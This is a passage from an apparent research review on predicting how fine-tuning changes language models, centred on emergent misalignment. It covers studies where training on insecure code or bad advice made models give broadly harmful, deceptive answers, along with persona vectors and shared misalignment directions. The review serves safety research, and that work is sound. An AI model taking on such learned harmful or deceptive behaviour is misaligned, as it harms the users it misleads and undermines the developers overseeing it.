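This objection is correct within limits. A developer even has an advantage over an astronomer, because the developer knows every weight in θ0 exactly. But six numbers describe a planet's position and velocity, while θ0 consists of billions, and nobody knows which few combinations of them matter. The developer can feed all of them into T, but that amounts to running the fine-tuning.

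A system with many parts can still have a simple description. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet for a fixed amount of gas in a fixed volume, the temperature is enough to predict the pressure. People used thermometers and gas laws long before they had a good theory of molecules, so they could predict pressure from temperature without understanding why the method worked.

A short summary S of pretrained models would be enough for some target of prediction if, whenever

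S(θ0) = S(θ0′),

fine-tuning θ0 and θ0′ on the same data gave nearly the same value for the target. Temperature passes this test for pressure because collisions keep redistributing energy among the molecules, so almost all arrangements with the same temperature soon behave alike. It fails for the position of a particular molecule. Nothing in fine-tuning plays the role of the collisions. The weights usually stay close to where they started, so details of θ0 can survive into θ1. The only way to find out whether a summary is sufficient is to test it for each target.

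Some measurements clearly fail to predict the results of fine-tuning. Pretraining loss did not identify which of Yang and Park's city models would generalize, and the toy models showed that even a complete record of behaviour can be insufficient. Other measurements partly succeed. The linear readability of a relation predicts fairly well how far fine-tuning will extend it to new cases. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on almost any trait shifted its other traits in a characteristic way, and this average shift closely matched the difference between the model and its base version (a correlation of 0.88). Knowing that the model drifts back towards its base version is therefore enough to predict a good deal of the spillover, but it does not explain why the drift occurs, and it cannot predict effects that depend on which trait the developer trained.

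### Whether models share a representation

Finding a summary would be much easier if all capable models represented the world in the same way, because researchers could describe one model thoroughly and reuse the description for the others. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the models become more capable. Their evidence included growing similarity between models trained on images and models trained on text.

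*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this similarity was an artefact of model size. With a limited number of test inputs, some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated representations if each contains many numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match is higher by chance.

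To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs, so that its activations for a picture were paired with the other model's activations for an unrelated caption. They repeated this many times to find how high the scores rise by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text.

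Centred kernel alignment, which compares the models' complete tables of similarities between inputs, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. A measure that compares only each input's ten nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

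The effect of fine-tuning depends on more than which inputs are nearest neighbours. Suppose that two models both represent input b as most similar to a and next most similar to c. The inner products of b with a and c are 0.9 and 0.8 in the first model, and 0.9 and 0.1 in the second. If the later layers respond alike, training on b changes the output on c eight times as much in the first model as in the second. Agreement on nearest neighbours also gives little information about inputs that are far apart, such as a request for code and a question about boredom, which matter for emergent misalignment.

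It remains unclear what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain the conflicting results by arranging the criteria for similarity in a lattice, which orders them by how they relate to each other. They add that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ on another. A forecaster who wanted to apply one model's description to another would therefore have to check that the two models' representations match on the inputs where spillover might occur.

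Behaviour gives more direct evidence than activations about whether fine-tuning results carry over between models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other Qwen and Llama models on their datasets, and 72% of the datasets increased the behaviour in all five. They infer that the side effects are largely properties of the data. This counts against the claim that hidden differences between pretrained models usually matter, but perhaps less than it seems. The test was whether a dataset raised the behaviour detectably above the new model's normal rate, so the size of the effect could still differ greatly between models. Some of the transfer may also come from a general effect of fine-tuning, such as fewer refusals and disclaimers.

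Transfer was also weaker for surprising effects, where a forecaster would need it most. Of the datasets whose effects all three language-model judges had predicted, 84% raised the behaviour in all five models, compared with only 53% of those whose effects no judge had predicted. The surprising effects seem to depend more on the particular model.

### The knowledge that each prediction requires

The grade of knowledge a forecaster needs depends on the target:

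| Target of prediction | Lowest grade that serves | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a known test after a cheap run | Running | The developer can fine-tune a copy, preferably with several seeds |
| Benchmark score for many candidate datasets | Measuring | Hundreds of earlier runs on the same model are available |
| Change on a chosen set of inputs, without a full run | Measuring | Training stays close to linear |
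| Change on inputs that nobody has thought to test | Summarising | The summary covers those inputs |
| Fine-tuning results for a model that does not exist yet | Understanding | No trend from earlier models can be extended to it |

Measuring an input may be enough to predict the direction of a change but not its size. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a forecast made before training was right that an unintended behaviour would become more common, but it put the rate at 23.2% when the actual rate was 63.4%.

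A developer needs understanding only when there is nothing to run or measure, for instance when choosing a pretraining recipe so that the model will respond well to later fine-tuning. Understanding would also help the developer see where a summary stops working. For example, the ideal gas law fails when a gas is cold enough to condense, and someone who knew only the law would have to cool a gas to find this out.

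Predicting an effect of fine-tuning can require less understanding of the pretrained model once someone has identified the effect. Before February 2025, predicting emergent misalignment would have required a summary of the model that connected insecure code with questions about boredom. Developers now know to ask those questions, and for a run of 6,000 examples they can fine-tune a copy of the model and count the misaligned answers.

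## Forecasts made from the pretrained model's activations

Recording a model's activations on some text takes far less compute than fine-tuning the model, and several research groups have tried to forecast the results of fine-tuning from these activations. Most of them study instruction-tuned models, so θ0 in this section has usually already had some post-training.

To make a true advance forecast, a researcher has to choose everything before the fine-tuned model exists, including the formula, the layer to read and the test questions. Few of these studies fully meet that standard.

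### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to forecast which prompts would draw harmful answers from a model with emergent misalignment. They ran the model before fine-tuning and recorded its activation h(x) in a middle layer at the last token of each test prompt x. They did the same for the n training prompts and took the average, or centroid:

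c = (h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)) / n

Their forecast is based on the distance

distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)

which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of six models, of 14 to 32 billion weights, on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. The test prompts were 822 real user requests to chatbots. To exclude requests that leave no room for harm, such as a plain translation, the researchers kept only those that a small Qwen model answered harmfully when told to be evil. GPT-5.4 then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

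Prompts closer to the centroid drew more harmful answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 over the 12 combinations. Before fine-tuning, the correlation for the same models was only −0.07, so fine-tuning must have produced the pattern.

The linear theory gives a reason to expect this, because one of the two factors in a layer's contribution to the kernel is h(x′) · h(x), the similarity of the activations. Averaging this factor over all the training prompts gives c · h(x), and dividing that by the lengths of c and h(x) gives the cosine. The distance is therefore a rough measure of one factor of the kernel at one layer.

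The correlation of −0.73 is across groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and averaged the scores in each group, which removes most of the scatter between individual prompts. If the relation is linear and the scatter is independent, a correlation of only −0.23 across single prompts would become −0.73 across groups of 20. Part of the scatter is noise in the scoring, since GPT-5.4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of 200 answers. Still, a forecast for a single question could be much less reliable than a forecast for a group.

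The researchers also report each model's best layer, which they could identify only after fine-tuning. This probably matters little, because the correlation was negative across many layers. The choice of distance measure can matter more. In Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, the activations all point in nearly the same direction but vary widely in length, so straight-line distance mostly reflects length. The correlation between straight-line distance and evilness has the opposite sign, so a forecaster who had chosen that measure in advance would have ranked the prompts backwards.

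Another possible confounder is how open-ended a prompt is, because an open question leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-ended prompts were closer to the three advice datasets but not much closer to the insecure code, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole result.

### Ranking prompts and predicting harm

The distance ranks prompts, but it does not predict whether a dataset will make a model harmful. Even for a dataset of good medical advice, some prompts will be closer than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, but the distances would have ranked the prompts for the other ten too.

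The distance also does not depend on the training settings, because the activations of θ0 are the same whichever learning rate the developer chooses. But the same study found that a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the performance on the trained task.

Li and colleagues found that the form of the data affects how much harm it causes. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a question about giving blood became a function that returned the bad advice, and they rewrote insecure code as advice. The models trained on the code versions gave misaligned answers 52.5% less often on average. The distance account can explain the direction of this result, because the advice versions look more like the test questions, but predicting a misalignment rate from distances would require a further formula.

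The distance also failed to predict the effects of small changes in wording. The researchers added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment. This barely changed the meaning, but it spread a question's average evilness score over a range of 51.5 to 74.1 points, depending on the model. The distance correlated with these changes in score at only −0.06 to −0.12.

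### Predictors fitted to a model that already exists

To predict the effect of the added tokens, Li and colleagues fitted a direction v to the activations from before fine-tuning, so that

(h(x) − c) · v

came as close as possible to the fine-tuned model's evilness score on the 822 prompts. The activations here were averages over the response, not readings at the last prompt token. This predictor had correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with the effects of added tokens, and 0.33 to 0.42 with the effects of paraphrasing. However, fitting v requires the scores of the fine-tuned model. A developer could use it to find further dangerous prompts for a model that already exists, but not to decide whether to train that model.

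Zhang and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, made a similar kind of prediction. They took a prompt's activation h(x) from before fine-tuning and computed its squared projection on each of 150 random directions r:

(h(x) · r)²

They then used lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, to predict how harmless a fine-tuned model's answers would be on a scale from 0 to 100. The models were two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, which they fine-tuned with low-rank updates on insecure code or risky financial advice.

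On questions left out of the fitting, the predictor explained between 22% and 52% of the variance. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average. It did almost as well with activations from the base model as with those from the instruction-tuned model, explaining 27% to 48% of the variance. So some of what makes a question risky was already present after pretraining. The base model's own harmlessness scores were a weaker signal, with an average correlation of about 0.30 with the fine-tuned models' scores.

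Here too, the regression was fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on most of the questions before it predicted the rest. Forecasting the results before fine-tuning would require fitting the regression on one fine-tuning run and testing it on another. This might work only partly, because different training datasets in the study produced different patterns of harm across questions. Activations recorded before training therefore cannot determine the pattern without information about the training data.

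Another test in the same study comes closer to explaining why activations are informative. Zhang and colleagues found the 128 directions along which the training prompts' activations varied most, then measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay along them. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variance in how closely fine-tuning's change to the test prompt's activation resembled its changes to the training prompts' activations. Overlap with 128 random directions explained 3%. At the last layer, overlap with the training directions explained only 26%. The test measured changes in activations, not harm, but it supports the idea that fine-tuning affects inputs in similar ways if the original model represents them similarly.

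### Sparse autoencoders

Distances between whole activations combine everything the model encodes about a prompt. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to split an activation into more specific features. It has two parts:

s = encoder(h), ĥ = decoder(s)

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list s, and the decoder computes an approximation ĥ of h from that list. Training reduces the reconstruction error |ĥ − h|² while keeping most entries of s at zero. After training, each entry often responds to one recognizable property of the text, such as mathematical definitions, though the method doesn't guarantee this.

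Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used this tool to forecast how fine-tuning on mathematics would affect a model's performance in other subjects. Their two-step method does not use the fine-tuned model.

1. They put two worked examples from the training data in the prompt and found the 100 features whose values changed most. The idea is that examples in a prompt change roughly the same features as fine-tuning on them does.
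2. For each other subject, they measured how much these 100 features changed when five worked examples from that subject were in the prompt.

If D is the set of 100 features, the transferability score for a subject is the average over its questions x of

Σ (sⱼ(examples, x) − sⱼ(x))²

where the sum runs over the features j in D. A high score means that the subject makes heavy use of the features that fine-tuning is likely to change.

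For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of the 100 predicted features were among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Two random sets of 100 from this autoencoder's 28,672 features would share fewer than one feature on average. The scores also correlated with the size of the accuracy change, at 0.81, 0.78 and 0.77 for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on code or on health conversations instead, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.71.

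This is nearly an advance forecast, but the researchers chose the subjects for the main test after fine-tuning, taking those whose accuracy had changed the most and the least. Leaving out the subjects in the middle makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. The score also predicts the size of a change but not whether accuracy will rise or fall, which mattered little here because accuracy fell in almost every subject.

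In the same study, the similarity between the activations for the training data and for each subject had a correlation of only 0.11 with the change in accuracy. Li and colleagues obtained strong results from distances, but they predicted harmful answers to individual prompts, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues predicted accuracy in whole subjects. A measure of similarity that predicts one kind of change need not predict the other. For example, a subject may lose accuracy because fine-tuning damages an ability it shares with mathematics, even if its questions look quite different overall.

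The method worked poorly for reinforcement learning, where adding worked examples to the prompt often didn't change the same features that training changed. A score computed from the features that training did change again correlated strongly with the change in accuracy. So the method's weakness was in predicting what the model would learn, which is harder when the model generates its own training responses.

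### Overlapping features

A sparse autoencoder finds many more features than an activation has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and some overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this overlap causes emergent misalignment, and derives the effect from the gradient.

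The basic argument is short. Suppose that each feature is a direction of length 1, and that the model reads feature j from an activation h as fⱼ · h. Training tries to increase one target feature, f₁ · h. The gradient of that quantity with respect to h is f₁, so a small step of size η changes the activation by ηf₁. The reading of every other feature then changes by

η (fⱼ · f₁)

The reading for fⱼ stays the same if fⱼ is at right angles to f₁, but it rises if the two overlap, even though nothing in the training data was a reason to increase it.

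For example, suppose an activation has two dimensions, with "insecure code" in the direction (1, 0), "malice" in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "arithmetic" in the direction (0, 1). Training that raises insecure code by 1 along its direction also raises malice by 0.6 and leaves arithmetic unchanged. If pretraining had put malice at (−0.6, 0.8), the same training would have lowered malice by 0.6.

Minegishi and colleagues tested the account in five models from the Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss families, with 2 to 27 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders and found that features tied to data that causes misalignment were closer to features for harmful behaviour than features tied to other data were. This was also true for bad advice about health, careers and law.

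The researchers then removed the training examples closest to the harmful features, which reduced misalignment by 34.5%. This worked much better than removing examples at random, and better than removing those that a language model judged harmful. The result is useful evidence because it comes from intervening on the proposed cause, not just measuring a correlation. A developer could apply such a filter before training if the harmful features can be identified without first making a misaligned model. But about two thirds of the misalignment remained, and the filter may also remove the most harmful examples, which would reduce misalignment under almost any explanation of its cause.

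### Persona vectors

Forecasters can also choose a direction in advance because it stands for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced such directions in 2025 under the name persona vectors. As Li and colleagues describe the method, Chen's team gave a model either an evil or a kind system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, and subtracted the resulting activations:

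v = average activation when evil − average activation when kind

To forecast a dataset's effect on the trait, one can compare its answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts. Write h(x, y) for the original model's activation as it reads answer y to prompt x, with y from the dataset and y₀ from the model itself. The predicted shift is the average of

(h(x, y) − h(x, y₀)) · v

The projection can be computed before fine-tuning, so it can serve as a forecast. Chen's team reported that projections of training data correlated with later changes in the traits. Unlike Li and colleagues' distance, the projection uses the answers as well as the prompts, so it should distinguish good medical advice from bad even if both datasets contain the same questions.

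*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) independently supports the claim that these directions come from pretraining. Vectors for four traits, taken from an early stage of pretraining, still changed the corresponding behaviour when added to the fully post-trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning uses existing directions, but it does not show that any particular dataset will push the model along them.

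The names of the directions may also be misleading. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used almost the same formula after fine-tuning, with the fine-tuned model's answers as y and the result divided by the standard deviation of the original model's projections. In a model fine-tuned on human answers, "evil" rose by 1.5 standard deviations, but "impolite" rose by 2.4, "apathetic" by 2.1 and "humorous" by 1.6. People may write more bluntly than chatbots do, and some of that bluntness may register as evil. The paper treats the projections as measurements, not as independent assessments of a model's psychology.

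### The first training step

A forecaster who can compute gradients as well as activations can calculate where the first training step will push the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf paired a misaligned and an aligned answer to each test prompt, and defined the margin M as the log-probability of the first minus that of the second. The forecast for a prompt is

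∇M(θ0) · u, where u = −sign(∇L(θ0))

Here L is the training loss and u is the direction of the Adam optimizer's first step. This expression is essentially the Adam kernel that Malladi and colleagues derived, summed over the training set, with the margin as the output.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model and measured the margins at six points, up to step 375. The forecasts correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80. They are closer to true advance forecasts than the fitted predictors' results are, because computing them requires only θ0, the data and the test answers.

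Again, the forecast was much better at comparing prompts than datasets. Nadaf applied it to the insecure code and to the control data, where the user gives an educational reason for wanting the same code. The two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.99 across prompts, and the forecasts for insecure code were only about 7% higher. So the method mostly found prompts whose margins move easily under either dataset. After normalizing for size, even ordinary chat data had a slightly stronger first-step effect on the margins than insecure code did.

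The margin was also an imperfect proxy for behaviour. In free answers to the standard questions, the models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the order forecast for the two datasets.

### Whether bad data share one direction

Forecasting would be much simpler if all harmful datasets pushed a model in the same direction, because researchers could find that direction once for each model and measure how far a new dataset would push along it. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different datasets of bad advice shared such a direction. The directions they extracted from the misaligned models' activations mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 across datasets.

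Li and colleagues repeated the extraction with a wider range of data. They fine-tuned one Olmo model and one Qwen model, each with 32 billion weights, and averaged the similarities over all layers:

| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
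| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Directions from datasets in a conversational format were similar, but directions from code were not. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. A forecaster who relied on one universal direction would have expected both removals to lower the share.

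These results count strongly against a direction that works for every dataset. It is less clear what the code direction represents. A model trained on code sometimes answers ordinary questions with code, so its direction may mix misalignment with format. Li and colleagues' comparison also does not include removing a random direction, which would show whether the increase to 15.28% was specific to the insecure-code direction.

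The same team argues that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models before fine-tuning, which were either told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. In the fine-tuned models, evilness fell with distance from the training data (mean correlation −0.75). The mean correlation was −0.08 for models told to be evil and 0.43 for models shown examples.

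This is good evidence against a wholesale switch to a character that is equally evil everywhere, but the averages combine very different results. When told to be evil, the Olmo model had a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as after fine-tuning, while Gemma's was 0.69. The persona selection model also does not require the character to be equally evil in every context. If the prompt affects which character the model simulates, an evil one could appear more often on prompts that resemble the training data.

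### Evidence for a structure that already exists

Nadaf looked for shared structure in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the differences in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf summarized these differences with four directions for each of four subjects, one of which was code. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

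The overlap alone proves little, because subspaces for writing style overlapped even more. The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing the shared persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised misaligned answers from 0.0% to as much as 45.4%. However, removing the persona directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in the training data, so the intervention did not separate this narrow harm from broader misalignment.

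Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also found components shared across fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked each model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, by how much they pushed activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9%, from 50.7% to 12.5% and from 41.7% to 11.1%. The final test used only nine prompts, and none of the training data was code.

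The difference in data explains much of the apparent conflict. Haseeb and Tahir compared only models trained on advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for such models. Nadaf compared the changes in three independently fine-tuned models, but these had also trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Nadaf derived the code subspace from prompts given to the original model, so it shows that a shared direction was available for code, not that fine-tuning on insecure code would mainly use it. When Nadaf mixed pairs of bad datasets, financial and sports advice together raised the probability of misaligned answers more than their separate effects would suggest, but pairs that included code showed no such extra effect.

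The training method may also explain part of the conflict. Nadaf studied models with low-rank updates, as did Haseeb and Tahir, whereas Li and colleagues trained all the weights. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), low-rank training on insecure code moved Qwen2.5 towards an existing persona direction (a projection of +15.1 for a rank-1 update), but full fine-tuning moved it the opposite way (−16.1). The method cannot explain all of the conflict, because Li and colleagues found strong similarity between advice datasets even with full fine-tuning.

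### What would decide the dispute

The two accounts compare as follows:

| | One shared direction | Dependence on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Different harmful datasets push the model along the same existing direction | The data determine the direction of the change and the prompts it affects |
| Best evidence | Removing Nadaf's persona directions during training prevented misalignment | Directions from code and advice were almost unrelated in Li and colleagues' Olmo model |
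| Main difficulty | Removing the insecure-code direction made a medical-advice model worse | Directions found without any harmful training can induce misalignment |
| Gap in the evidence | Few comparisons between models trained on code and on advice | No low-rank training and no random-direction control |

The accounts are partly about different things. In a rank-1 update, b (a · h(x)), a determines which prompts the update affects, and b is the vector it adds. Li and colleagues' distance is a forecast about a, while a shared misalignment direction would describe b. Harm could therefore fall with distance from the training data even if every harmful dataset had the same b. The real disagreement is over whether b is the same for code and advice.

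Researchers could settle this by training copies of one model on the same harmful content, written either as advice or as code, using both low-rank updates and full fine-tuning. They would then extract each copy's misalignment direction while it reads the same set of answers, so that a habit of writing code does not affect the comparison. If the directions agree across formats, the earlier difference was probably an artefact of the extraction. If they differ by format only under full fine-tuning, the training method is responsible. If they differ by format under both methods, the data-dependent account of b is correct.

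The interventions should also use a direction fixed before training. The shared-direction account predicts that removing Nadaf's persona directions will prevent misalignment from insecure code as well as bad advice, and under full fine-tuning as well as low-rank training. The data-dependent account predicts that the effect will vary with the dataset. Every comparison needs a matching test with random directions.

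A forecast could get a model's overall misalignment rate right and still be wrong about whether the model will deceive users or encourage them to take dangerous risks. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. If one direction in a model's activations explained all of its misaligned behaviour, datasets that pushed the model equally far along that direction should produce the same mixture of behaviours.

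## What interpretability would have to supply

Forecasts from activations work best when someone already knows which prompts, subjects or traits to check. To predict spillover that nobody has thought to test for, a forecaster would need a summary of the pretrained model. That summary would most likely come from interpretability research, which tries to explain how networks compute their outputs.

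### Requirements for the kernel, the features and the prior

For the kernel, a forecaster would need to know which inputs share gradients, and why. Over any fixed population of inputs, one can write the kernel as a sum

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

where each φ is a function of the input and the positive numbers λ get smaller from term to term. If a few terms dominated, and someone could say in words which property of the input each φ measured, those sentences would summarise the kernel. A large term that was high both for undisclosed security holes and for cruel answers to a bored user would have warned of emergent misalignment.

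The forecaster needs a list of features complete enough that whatever is missing cannot determine the result. A small unexplained part of the activations is harmless only if it does not vary systematically across examples. Suppose a list accounts for 99% of the squared length of the activation on each of 6,000 training examples. The described part has length 10 and points in an unrelated direction each time, while the missing part has length 1 and always points the same way. If a training step adds up the examples with equal weight, the described parts mostly cancel and reach a total length of about 775, but the missing parts reach 6,000. This case is extreme, because real activations on 6,000 pieces of code would also share many described directions.

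Sampling from the pretrained model gives the probabilities of its outputs. To work out the prior, a forecaster would also need to know the candidate explanations of the training data and how strongly training from the pretrained weights θ0 favours each one.

Current tools mostly address the features. Google DeepMind has released sparse autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion weights, with matching versions for the pretrained and chat models, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The same team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Researchers can compute parts of the kernel, but the resulting table of numbers is not yet a description. For the prior, the persona selection model provides candidate explanations but not their probabilities. Singular learning theory, discussed below, provides a way to compare explanations that someone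 has already found.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that it reproduces.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this score can be very misleading. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values, often at the same positions whatever the text. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction therefore accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction almost perfectly gets a high score, however badly it reconstructs the rest. The paper's autoencoder for this layer explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

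When Delisle and Tan trained the autoencoder after removing the dominant direction, the error on the rest of the activation fell by about a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Their autoencoders were fairly small, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, so larger ones might do better. But *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fitted a trend to autoencoders of increasing size on one layer of Gemma 9B, and the curve levels off at about 18.6% unexplained variance.

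Explained variance also does not show whether the features on the list are the ones the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They found almost only the most frequent features.

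Missing the rare features is particularly bad for predicting fine-tuning, because a fine-tuning set can make a rare property common. Few web pages show an assistant adding a security hole to a beginner's program without saying so, but all 6,000 insecure-code examples do. Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that only tries to reproduce the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If fine-tuning data later contained one without the other, the autoencoder's combined entry could not show which of the two the data affected.

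For real models, nobody has the true list to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues used a control. They fixed part of each autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how easily a language model could explain their features (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that a list is right.

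Sparse autoencoders also do not produce a single list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features recurred. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger autoencoders contain features missing from smaller ones, and that many of a large autoencoder's features are combinations of features from a smaller one.

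This instability matters less for some forecasts than for others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that fail to recur still span much the same subspaces from one seed to the next. An inner product between two activations within a subspace is the same whichever axes describe the subspace, so a numerical forecast based on the subspace could still hold after a change of seed. A summary in words could not, because it describes the particular axes. An incomplete list of features cannot rule out a side effect, but it can be good enough for a limited purpose. The autoencoder forecasts of lost accuracy after training on mathematics correlated strongly with the real changes, although nobody had shown that those lists were complete.

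### Activations and gradients

Even a complete list of features would describe only what the model represents. The kernel also depends on how the rest of the network uses each feature.

A network with two features makes the difference visible. Let p be 1 if a text is about code and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if the speaker wants to do harm and 0 otherwise. The network represents them with the activations v₁p and v₂q and then returns

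f = u₁v₁p + u₂v₂q

If training can change all four weights, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (u₁² + v₁²) pp′ + (u₂² + v₂²) qq′

The inner product of the activations is v₁²pp′ + v₂²qq′, which does not include u₁ or u₂. Suppose pretraining left v₁ at 3 and u₁ at 0, so the model represents the topic strongly but does not use it for this output. Suppose it also left v₂ at 0.1 and u₂ at 10, so the model represents intent only faintly, but that representation has a large effect on the output.

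A fine-tuner trains the network on harmful code, where p and q are both 1.

| Other input | p | q | Inner product of activations with the training input | Kernel value with the training input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmful conversation | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 100.01 |

If training raises the output on harmful code from 1 to 2, the output on harmful conversation rises from 1 to about 1.92, and the output on harmless code rises only from 0 to 0.08. Someone who looked only at the activations would expect training to affect other code and leave conversation alone. Adding u₁ and u₂ to the description would correct this prediction, but a real network has many layers between a feature and the output, and a feature's effect can vary between inputs.

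In one experiment, knowing which directions in activation space carry a trait was not enough to tell which weight changes would produce it. Nadaf first prevented emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by removing a few persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Nadaf then left the activations alone and removed the same directions from the weight gradient, so that training could not use that part of each update. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the removal. It evidently reached the same behaviour through other weight changes. This experiment covered only one model, trained with low-rank updates, and it does not show that gradients are generally uninformative. Nadaf's forecasts from the first training step used gradients with some success.

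### Components that matter only after fine-tuning

An accurate description of the pretrained model can also become outdated during fine-tuning. This is a problem for developers who identify the parts of a model that matter for a task and then train only those parts.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a circuit for each task during fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task. As training went on, circuits moved to different components, even for tasks the model could already do. Attention components changed much more than the layers that process each token separately.

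An overlapping team then tried to forecast where the important parts would end up. The method of Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, starts from a standard estimate of a component's importance. One runs the model on a normal input and on an altered one, such as the same sentence with a different name, and computes

E = (normal activation − altered activation) × (gradient of the output with respect to the activation)

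E is large if the component responds to the alteration and the output depends on that response. Since E depends on the weights, it has a gradient of its own, S(θ). The researchers briefly fine-tune the model on 1% of the data, with 1% of the usual learning rate, and record the small weight change Δ. They assume that full fine-tuning will continue in this direction for K times the distance, which gives the forecast

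E(θ1) ≈ E(θ0) + ½ [S(θ0) + S(θ0 + KΔ)] · KΔ

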